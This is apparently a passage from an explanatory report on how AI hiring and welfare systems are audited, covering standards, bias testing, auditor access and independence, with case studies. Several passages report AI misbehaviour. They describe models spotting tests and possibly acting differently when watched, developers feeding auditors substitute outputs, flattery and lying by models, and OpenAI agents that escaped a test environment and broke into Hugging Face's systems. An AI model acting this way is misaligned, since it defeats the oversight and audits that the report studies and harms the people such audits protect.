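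- Scoping: auditors review the intended use and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
- Mapping: they identify the people involved, interview them and begin a list of ways in which the system could fail.
- Artifact collection: they check that the documents exist, including descriptions of the data and the model.
- Testing: they try to provoke the failures on the list, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
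- Reflection: they compare the results with the principles, agree a plan of repairs with the engineers and write the report.

The testing stage makes the procedure more than a pure process audit. Raji and colleagues illustrated it with two hypothetical projects. The first was a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the audit's suggestions included more varied training data and an opt-in screen. The second was a tool for screening reports of child abuse, which they thought the company might have to stall or cancel. They did not settle how nearly equal a system's performance across groups must be, and they acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine.

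ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, covers a company's "management system" for AI, meaning its policies, objectives and processes. Outside firms can certify companies against it. The standard, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) reproduces unchanged, requires a company to write an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, run internal audits at planned intervals, and have top management review the results. When the company finds that it has broken a requirement, it must deal with the consequences, look for the cause and for similar cases, and check that any correction worked.

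An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, five of which concern data. The company need not adopt all of them, but it must justify each inclusion and exclusion in a "statement of applicability". Under one of the data controls, it defines its own requirements for data quality and ensures that its data meet them. Under the accompanying guidance, it should consider bias and adjust the data and model until fairness is "acceptable for the use case". The company also chooses its performance metrics and the values it will accept, and is advised to consult experts and consider what affected people expect. The standard therefore prescribes some of the procedure but leaves the metric and the pass mark to the provider. Two certified companies could sell competing hiring tools and tolerate very different gaps between men and women, although both would still have to obey the law.

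iTeh Standards (2026), an online catalogue, lists a European edition of the standard. European adoption alone does not give a provider the AI Act's presumption of conformity, and a separate standard, EN 18286, deals with the quality management that the Act requires.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, in addition to the general rules for certifying management systems (ISO, 2025). Under the final draft, dated January 2025, a certifier may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits, even under another name (ISO, 2025). The draft also requires the audit team to have collective knowledge of AI methods, the relevant law and the client's line of business, and the certifier to hold insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to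 its clients' turnover.

The draft bases the length of an audit on how many people work on the client's AI systems, with adjustments for other factors. Headcount is a reasonable guide to how many interviews an auditor needs but a poor one to how many people the client could harm, since a provider with twelve engineers can score a million job applicants a year.

### A prototype for outside auditors

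ISO/IEC 42001 lists what a company must have in place, but an auditor also needs questions to ask and a way to grade the answers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides both. The Carnegie Mellon University team prefers "assurance" to "audit" because it wants a constructive exercise that can begin before a system exists.

Their prototype has four tools. A responsibility matrix shows how much responsibility each of six groups, from company leaders to the people the system affects, has at each stage of the system's life. An interview protocol lists questions for each group. A maturity matrix describes four levels of practice for each topic, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". One topic is whether the system suits the organisation, and a team is lagging on it if it has not considered how people do the task today. The assessor gives each topic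 separate grades for process and outcome. The last tool is a report template with four possible overall grades. The assessor gives the lowest if they did not get enough access to judge, and the other three range from falling short of baseline expectations to meeting the best current practice.

The team tried the prototype on two real systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. They also presented the framework to six experts in auditing and governance.

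The interviews did uncover problems. The firm had built the tagging tool under pressure from leaders who wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The designer described the work as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who used the system wanted to know what happened to the people it affected but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that system, so some knowledge of it had been lost. Kim and colleagues conclude that assessors with limited resources should start early, while people remember their decisions and can still change them easily.

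The experts mostly found the framework clear and comprehensive, but one thought it too general, and some expected different assessors to reach inconsistent judgements. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party assessment.

This is thin support for an audit method, as Kim and colleagues largely recognise. They collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, so they did not test the half of the matrix that deals with outcomes. They relied on what people told them, which the accounting standard ranks as the weakest kind of evidence. They also used the tagging tool to help design the matrix before assessing the tool with it, which makes the good fit less impressive. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, one of the largest audit firms. The pilots do show that a few hours of structured interviews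 can reveal planning failures that no test of the software would. It is still unknown whether two assessors would give the same system the same grade.

### Systems with parts from several companies

The example so far assumes that the provider built the whole hiring tool itself. In practice, it might rent a language model from another company to read the CVs and pass the scores to a third company's scheduling software. The model's supplier could then change every score by updating the model, even if the provider's records were in perfect order.

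*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews the literature on audits that examine how such parts work together. It covers 58 documents, selected from 4,259 that were screened. The searches ended in November 2024, so the review omits later work. It distinguishes three kinds of connection: between the components of one system, between a system and the people and workplace around it, and between two or more AI systems.

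Most of this literature consists of plans. Some 65.5 per cent of the documents propose an audit approach instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5 per cent refer to an established standard or certification. Nearly 75 per cent use an internal approach, and only 44.8 per cent use the word "auditor" directly. Across the 58 documents the reviewers counted 33 different qualities that audits claim to assess. Technical performance is the most common, at 69 per cent. The three qualities that concern integration itself are rare:

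| Quality | What the auditor asks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | Do the connected parts work properly together? | 10.3% |
| Completeness | Does each part of the process have everything it needs? | 8.6% |
| Oversight | Is it clear who has authority over each connection? | 6.9% |

Some audits claim to assess a system but measure only the model inside it. Davis and colleagues mention one such audit, of software for diagnosing melanoma, that reports figures such as the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects. This happens partly because an outside auditor, or even the provider, may have no right to inspect a supplier's model. Only about a quarter of the documents discuss involving outside vendors.

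An audit of the hiring tool should also cover the connections between the provider and its supplier. The auditor can ask whether the supplier must announce changes to its model, who at the provider receives the notice, and whether anyone then repeats the bias checks. If the contract requires no notice, the provider's own control is badly designed, no matter how carefully its analyst works.

### An orderly process can still produce a harmful tool

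The main objection to process audits is that a provider can follow good procedures and still sell a biased tool. Suppose every batch stays within the five-point limit, but the tool learns to mark down applicants with career breaks, which are more common among the women in those batches. Women then score lower than equally able men, even though all 59 sampled records are in order. Raji and colleagues compare such cases to a power plant that produces electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings. Kim and colleagues also worry that companies will go through an assessment for show.

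Defenders of process audits can cite aviation's safety record, but it doesn't show how much the audits contribute, because aircraft makers also test their aircraft and many other organisations work on safety. Raji and colleagues credit the auditable procedures of industries such as aerospace and medicine with large gains in safety, and cite a rate of one commercial airline accident per two million flights. Yet two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to the incident analyses that Davis and colleagues cite, Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review. The crashes are evidence that neglecting a process can cause deaths, and that such neglect can go unnoticed even in a heavily audited industry.

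Some legal duties, such as the AI Act's duty on bias, concern the provider's process, and an auditor can check them only through the provider's records and staff. If a company never checked whether its tool scored men and women differently, the tool might still score them equally by luck. It would then do well in testing, but the company would be in breach, and nobody there would notice if the next version were worse.

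That reply justifies using a process audit to check a process duty, but it does not establish that the duty protects job applicants. Legislators presumably imposed the duty because they believed that providers who look for bias sell less biased tools. That is plausible, but Kim and colleagues did not try to show it and think doing so would take long-term studies across many fields. Until those studies are done, the hospital can take a clean process audit as good evidence that the provider looks for bias, but as much weaker evidence that the tool has none. A failed audit can be more informative. If the analyst never compared the batches, the provider has no basis for telling the hospital that the training data are sound.

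## Testing the system itself

To find out whether the hiring tool scores men and women differently, an auditor has to run it, look inside it, or study the decisions employers have made with it. Which of these he can do depends on what the provider and the employers let him see.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Legal duty it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Sending inputs and reading outputs | Use of the tool | Accuracy |
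| Paired applications that differ in one trait | Use of the tool | No direct discrimination (treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as sex) |
| Analysis of past decisions | Employers' records of applicants and results | No indirect discrimination (putting a group at a disadvantage without good reason) |
| Inspection of training data | The provider's data sets | Relevant and representative data |
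| Inspection of code and parameters | The source code and the trained model | Finding and correcting the causes of bias |
| Observation in use | An employer's staff and activity logs | Human oversight |

The AI Act contains the duties on accuracy, data, bias and human oversight. The bans on discrimination come from older equality laws.

### Sending inputs and reading outputs

An auditor with only a login can submit applications to the hiring tool and record the scores. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used this kind of access to test how well nine language models choose between job applicants. They used two of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to write a CV that exactly met a job's stated requirements. They then made a stronger version by adding up to three preferred qualifications, or a weaker one by removing required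 ones, so they knew which candidate was better.

When two CVs differed by a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger one about 90 per cent of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 55 per cent. Most of the mistakes were refusals to choose. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But an auditor can repeat the test on any tool, with new CVs that the provider cannot have trained it on.

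One clear mistake in a test like this proves that the tool has a fault, but a tool that passes might still fail on an application that nobody thought to submit.

### Paired applications

In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for one detail, usually a name that suggests a particular sex or race. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models this way in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They gave each model 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American job advertisements and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview.

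GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, invited only the candidate with a typically white name in 953 pairs, and only the candidate with a typically black name in 443. The difference is 510 pairs, or 2.1 per cent of the total. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured black names, by up to 3.0 percentage points. An auditor who tested the hiring tool in 2023 would therefore have little idea how it behaves now if the provider has since replaced the underlying model.

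Because everything else in the two applications is the same, a consistent gap in scores must come from the name. This makes paired tests good evidence of direct discrimination, but they can miss indirect discrimination. The previous section described a tool that marks down applicants for career breaks, which are more common among women. If an auditor changes "James" to "Sarah" on a CV with a career break, the score stays the same because both versions include the break.

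The results can also depend on how the auditor asks the question. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five language models 40,726 requests about invented job applicants, borrowers and patients. They asked for a rating, a yes or no, or a ranking of four people. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant gap for any demographic group. But in the rankings, the person listed first gained 0.11 places, an effect about as large as, or larger than, any they measured for race or sex. An auditor who always listed men first could mistake this effect for bias in favour of men.

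The models also identified almost all of the undisguised tests as tests. A system can behave differently during a test than in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests, so a good result in an obvious test is weaker evidence than the same result in ordinary use.

### Past decisions, and how many of them an auditor needs

To learn what happened to real applicants, the auditor needs the employers' records, which he can use to calculate the impact ratio for each employer. If the records also show how people performed after they were hired, he can estimate some error rates too, although nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. This analysis would reveal the effect of the career breaks but not its cause, since a gap between men and women might come from the tool, the employer's cut-off score or real differences in qualifications.

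The auditor also needs enough records. At the supermarket, 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women advanced. Suppose those are the true rates, and an auditor is planning a new audit that should detect the difference. He has to settle two risks in advance. The significance level is the risk of reporting a gap when there is none, and the convention is 5 per cent. The power is the chance of detecting a gap that does exist, and the convention is 80 per cent. On the normal curve these correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84. The number of applicants he needs in each group is:

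n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

The supermarket's 300 men and 200 women are too few, because an audit of that size would miss a true gap of ten percentage points more than a quarter of the time. Smaller gaps require much larger samples: halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of applicants needed. Telling 30 per cent from 25 per cent takes about 1,250 applicants in each group.

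For very small groups, no result can be conclusive. Suppose eight of the applicants use wheelchairs, and the tool rejects them all. If each had the same 30 per cent chance of passing as everyone else, all eight would fail about 6 per cent of the time (0.7 to the power of 8), which is just over the conventional limit of 5 per cent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates this boundary for groups of different sizes. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports simulations that detected the same gap of 0.15 in about 9 per cent of runs with a group of 5, and in about 95 per cent with a group of 120.

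Groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines traits. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands give 40 combinations. Suppose one of them, such as Asian women over 55, makes up 1 per cent of applicants. To detect a ten-point gap between this group and thousands of other applicants, the auditor needs about 150 of its members, and therefore the records of 15,000 applicants. Few employers have that many.

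He would also make 39 comparisons with the largest group. At the 5 per cent level, about two of these would look significant even if the tool were perfectly fair. Tightening the test to prevent this roughly doubles the number of people he needs in each group.

A verdict based on too few people is also easy to overturn. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), 17 pass-or-fail results were so close to the pass mark that sampling error alone made the verdicts uncertain. Six of those 17 verdicts changed when the same model ran under different numerical settings, while none of the 43 clearer verdicts did.

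An auditor who finds no significant gap for a small group should therefore not report that the tool is fair to that group. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends using other evidence in such cases, including the features the system uses and the organisation's documented practice. Paired tests also help, because the auditor can invent any number of applicants with a given combination of traits.

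### Looking inside: Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Training data show which people a model learned from. The code and parameters show which facts the model uses and how each one affects the score. Outsiders rarely get to see either, but an audit of a model in Rotterdam used both.

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam used machine learning to help decide which of its 30,000 or so welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1, and the city selected the people with the highest scores, on average 1,000 of them. Some received home visits, in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the material for an audit. The city handed over the source code, the list of 315 inputs and eventually the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but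 had accidentally left the data in the code of a web page of charts it sent to the reporters.

The data alone revealed a serious problem. People under 27 made up about 7 per cent of welfare recipients, so a representative data set would have contained about 880 of them, but this one contained 52. Yet age was the model's most important input, and younger people got higher scores. About half of the people in the data were labelled as having broken the rules, compared with 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients.

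The code contained a script for checking whether groups such as women were over-represented among the high scorers, but when the reporters asked, the city confirmed that it had not used the script. An auditor who read only the code might have credited the city with running this check.

The reporters then ran two kinds of test, counting the top tenth of scores as high-risk. In one, they compared the scores of groups as they appeared in the data, such as parents and people without children. In the other, they copied the whole data set and changed only one trait for everybody, so that each person got, for example, one score as a man and another as a woman.

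The two tests produced different results. Parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict. But when the reporters changed only parenthood, the figure for people with one child was 1.09, so most of the difference came from other facts that tend to go with having children. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing sex alone raised the score by almost 0.02, because women's other traits partly offset the penalty.

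Language mattered more. People were 2.2 times as likely to be rated high-risk with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination on grounds of origin. The penalties for different traits also added up. When the reporters gave everyone the traits of a migrant mother, people were more than five times as likely to be rated high-risk as when they gave everyone the traits of a single Dutch man.

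This is strong evidence that the model penalised people for these traits, but the reporters could not measure how often it was wrong because they never received the labels showing who had broken the rules. For example, they could not tell whether the women it flagged were more often innocent than the men. Changing one trait at a time can also produce unlikely combinations, such as a parent over 60 with a toddler. The reporters repeated their tests on synthetic data and got mostly similar results, and the city accepted the overall findings.

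### Outcomes without the records: Amsterdam

A later audit in Amsterdam included the outcomes that were missing in Rotterdam. The city had tried to build a fair model, called Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. Its 15 inputs did not include sex or nationality. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city could not legally share records of individuals, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and sent them the totals.

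City staff had re-investigated the applications that the first version flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship turned out to be 30 per cent more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. The city gave some training examples more weight and others less, and in tests most of this gap disappeared. It then used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023. This time Dutch citizens were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men. The model was also barely better than the old procedure at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the model that November.

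The arrangement protected applicants' privacy, but the reporters had to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, although the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results. The case also shows that tests before launch can miss problems. Amsterdam's revised model looked fair on old applications, and the problem appeared only when the city used it on new ones.

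### Watching people use the system

A tool's scores affect applicants only through how an employer uses them. Where recruiters can overrule the tool, as they can at the hospital, the auditor has to observe the recruiters too.

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, over 27 months and 58,765 vacancies. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 candidates. The recruiter could look through them before searching the database by hand, or skip them. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men:

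| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI system's top recommendations alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at them first | 0.85 |

Under the four-fifths rule, the AI system would have failed if tested alone, while the recruiters who used it would have passed. But the recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry or how hard the vacancy seemed to fill, so women may have been easier to find for the vacancies in the last row. Jobindex had also stopped asking for candidates' gender in 2021, so Kaya, who works there, and Bogers inferred much of it from first names.

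Other evidence on human review is less encouraging. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs using simulated AI advice that favoured some races. They followed the advice up to 90 per cent of the time. An auditor therefore cannot assume either way whether recruiters will correct a biased tool, and has to compare their decisions with the tool's scores, ideally in an experiment that randomly assigns which recruiters see the scores.

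### How much access is enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of access. Black-box access lets auditors send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about the system's internal workings, and white-box access lets auditors examine everything inside the model and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers the surrounding material, such as training data, source code, documents and the results of the developer's own tests.

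They argue against relying on black-box access for several reasons. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of a system's possible inputs, so they miss rare failures. The results depend on which inputs the auditors choose, and a developer who knows the test can correct the answers to those inputs without fixing the underlying fault. If the product includes a filter that blocks bad outputs, auditors cannot test the model without it. When auditors do find a fault, they learn little about its cause.

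White-box access helps with each of these. Auditors can calculate which small change to an input would worsen the output most, and so find failures far more efficiently than by guessing. They can also look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal state whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to adapt its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could use the same method to check whether the hiring tool's internal state reveals an applicant's sex.

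*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Black-box tests show how the actual system behaves, work on any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than tests that require deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that deeper access allows much more scrutiny. The practical disagreement is about whether the extra scrutiny justifies the risk.

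Developers worry that auditors could leak trade secrets. A leaked model could also be dangerous if criminals obtained it. When Google lobbied the EU over the AI Act in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that outside researchers often have only black-box access and that companies are becoming more restrictive.

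Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard:

- Technical: auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers through an interface that does not let them copy the model. Alternatively, they write their tests on a mock version, and the developer runs them on the real one.
- Physical: auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities, shows that on-site inspection can work in a sensitive industry.
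- Legal: auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

They admit that nobody yet knows how to build an interface that is secure but flexible enough for a rigorous audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes similar proposals for the largest AI developers, such as showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

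Auditors who work on site may still get little access. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

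Goyal and colleagues also measured how much access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model's internals each could access, how many queries it could make and how much computing capacity it had. The best use of resources depended on the question.

One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With enough computing capacity, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which anyone with enough outputs can calculate.

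Another task was to detect a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final predictions did no better than a coin toss, no matter how many queries they made. Auditors did better the more they could see of the model's internal workings.

A third task was to detect lies by four large language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors who could see one internal layer scored 0.92 after training on 100 replies. Auditors without that access scored 0.90 after training on 3,000. But even the auditors with full access and the most data dropped from 0.99 to 0.67 when tested on kinds of lies that were not in their training.

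The first two tasks used simple models with five inputs, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial systems, and better audit methods might achieve more with less access. The general lesson is still plausible, and the Rotterdam case supports it. The reporters there had the entire model but could not calculate an error rate because they lacked data on outcomes. An auditor who wants to know the hiring tool's impact ratio should likewise ask for records of more applicants before asking for the tool's parameters. If he has reason to doubt that the provider's answers come from the real tool, he should ask to inspect its internals.

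### Does the test measure what the law cares about?

An auditor with plenty of access and data can still measure the wrong thing. A test is valid for a legal duty if its result is good evidence about whether someone has met that duty.

Validity often fails because the data record something slightly different from what the law is about. In Rotterdam, the label for fraud also covered innocent mistakes. In Amsterdam, an application was "investigation-worthy" if city staff thought so, which the city admitted was subjective. A "wrongly flagged" applicant was therefore someone the model and the staff disagreed about. The hiring tool has the same problem if the auditor judges its accuracy by how often it agrees with recruiters, since recruiters can be biased or wrong.

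Castleman and colleagues avoid this problem by building CVs of known quality, but these CVs are somewhat less realistic. When they repeated their test with anonymised real CVs, the models picked the stronger candidate less often, by an average of nine percentage points. They describe a good score on their test as necessary but not sufficient for a valid hiring tool.

Names are an imperfect stand-in for race. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that names also suggest social class, so a paired test may record class prejudice as racism, or miss racism that a photograph or a dialect would have triggered.

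Fairness and accuracy also need separate tests. A hiring tool that picked applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 if enough people applied, but would be useless for finding good employees. A tool that reliably chose the better-qualified candidate could still favour men whenever two candidates were equally good. The AI Act sets requirements for both accuracy and bias, and passing a test for one is weak evidence of compliance with the other.

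Auditors can prevent some of these mistakes by making their choices before they see any results. Bogen recommends that they define in advance which results would be a concern, and disclose their methods, assumptions and the version of the system they tested. For the hiring tool, the auditor would write down which duty the audit tests, which applicants count, what "selected" means and how large a gap would matter. If the plan addresses the wrong question, a lawyer could then object while there is still time to change it.

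## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who has planned the right test and has all the access they need may still report a false result if the provider chose them, pays them and can replace them next year. An audit's reliability therefore depends partly on the auditor's independence.

Independence has at least four parts. Auditors are financially independent if their income doesn't depend on their conclusions. They are organisationally independent if they don't answer to the auditee's managers and didn't help build the system. They also need to be free to choose their methods, including what to test and when, and free to publish findings that the auditee dislikes.

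An auditor can be independent in some ways but not others. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents didn't answer to its managers, but they weren't free to ask whatever they liked or publish everything they found. An internal audit team might be free to choose its tests even though the provider pays all its salaries.

The auditor's financial dependence on the provider causes problems even when nobody offers a bribe. Suppose the hiring tool's provider can choose between two audit firms that follow the same procedure. One found unlawful bias in four of the last ten tools it examined, and the other has found none in forty. The provider only has to pick the second firm, and other audit firms will notice which one got the work. Competition on price makes this worse, because an auditor can cut its costs by measuring less carefully when both sides expect a clean report.

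### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat had a standard audit for highly polluting plants, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered these plants to commission an audit every year. Auditors had to be certified, visit three times a year, measure a set list of pollutants and report in a fixed format. Each pollutant had a legal limit, which served as the pass mark.

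In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement. Plants were paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. So many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

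The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings in unannounced "back-checks", usually within a couple of weeks.
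- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at some plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors beforehand. The readings for particles in the air show what the auditors had been doing. Under the old rules they reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit, while the back-checks put the figure at 41 per cent. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to pick one that passes without looking suspiciously good, and the reported values clustered just under the limit:

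| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new rules cut such reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors cannot explain the result. Auditors probably still made up some readings under the new rules, since their readings clustered below the limit more than the back-checks did.

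Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because of cleaner waste water. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the improvement, and they also faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

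The experiment is strong evidence that the whole package made auditors more honest, but the sample was too small to show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised.

### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe auditors have an incentive to please the client in every market for third-party audits, not only pollution audits, but they warn that their results may not hold in other sectors. For AI, the main difficulty is the back-check, in which someone else repeats some of the auditor's measurements to see whether they were accurate.

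In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same technology to measure the same pollutants at the same outlet, so a large and consistent difference between their readings was a sign of false reporting. Some AI evidence is even easier to check. If the provider keeps a copy of the version that the auditor tested, a second auditor can submit the same 2,000 paired applications and compare the scores. The second auditor can also recalculate an impact ratio from the same records and should get exactly the same number.

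Paying auditors for accuracy suits measurements much better than judgements. There is no agreed way to measure whether a provider's practices for detecting and correcting bias are adequate, and the AI Act sets no numerical limit, so two honest auditors could disagree. If a regulator paid them according to how closely they agreed with a second opinion, they would have a reason to guess the conventional answer, and an auditor who noticed an unusual harm might lose money by reporting it.

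A vague criterion also makes an auditor's bias harder to catch. An auditor in Gujarat had to invent a number to pass a polluting plant, but the hiring tool's auditor could pool the supermarket's applicants with the hospital's and report the ratio of 0.87 without falsifying any figure.

Where a law does set a pass mark, a regulator could look for the same clustering. An unusual number of impact ratios just above 0.8 would justify a closer look but would not prove fraud, since honest providers might adjust their tools until they just passed. Duflo and colleagues needed the back-checks to rule out the possibility that plants had cut pollution just enough to pass. Honest reports would also have less effect if nobody punished bad results, since the plants that cleaned up were the ones with the most to fear from the regulator.

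### The PIP breast implants

The European Union already relies on auditors chosen by the companies they audit. Member states designate organisations, called notified bodies, to carry out third-party conformity assessments, and a manufacturer can usually choose which one to hire. For example, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to assess its silicone breast implants.

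TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with an industrial gel that was not in the design TÜV had approved. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after TÜV had inspected PIP's premises 13 times. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, the scandal affected about 30,000 women in France, more than 18,000 of whom had their implants removed.

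EU law required TÜV to examine the design, audit the quality system on site and return for periodic inspections. TÜV could also visit unannounced and request any data it needed. A German patient argued that it should have used these powers. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2017) held that a notified body such as TÜV had no general duty to visit unannounced, test devices or read business records. But once it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all necessary steps.

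TÜV had such evidence, according to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023). PIP deleted records of its unapproved gel purchases from its database, but it did not falsify its records of the approved gel. Those records showed that PIP bought no approved gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in audits from November 2004 onwards. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed it.

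In a second judgment the same day, the Cour de cassation (2023) described auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary who found important and recurring departures from the approved quality system, but played them down and recommended keeping the certificate. The auditors had also grown steadily closer to the manufacturer.

In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland points out that the criminal courts convicted PIP and its managers of defrauding it, and argues that its role was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants. But the company could have been careless as well as deceived, since comparing the gel PIP bought with the implants it made is a check of procedures and needs no laboratory.

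The civil courts took years to settle whether TÜV was at fault. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that judgment in 2018, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts. In February 2021, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence upheld TÜV's liability and accepted claims from 13,456 women, with a provisional €3,000 each (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The Cour de cassation agreed in 2023 that TÜV had breached its duties, but it sent the question of damages to another court because the Aix judges had held TÜV liable for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began. In Germany, every court that ruled before the case reached the Federal Court of Justice found TÜV not liable, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight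 now on the Notified Bodies*.

Liability could in principle offset an auditor's wish to please the client by making a lenient report expensive. The Court of Justice of the European Union helped victims by finding that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but it left the conditions for liability to national law (*The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case*, 2017). Because an auditor might have to pay in one country but not in another, and only a decade later, liability gives auditors a weak incentive to be strict.

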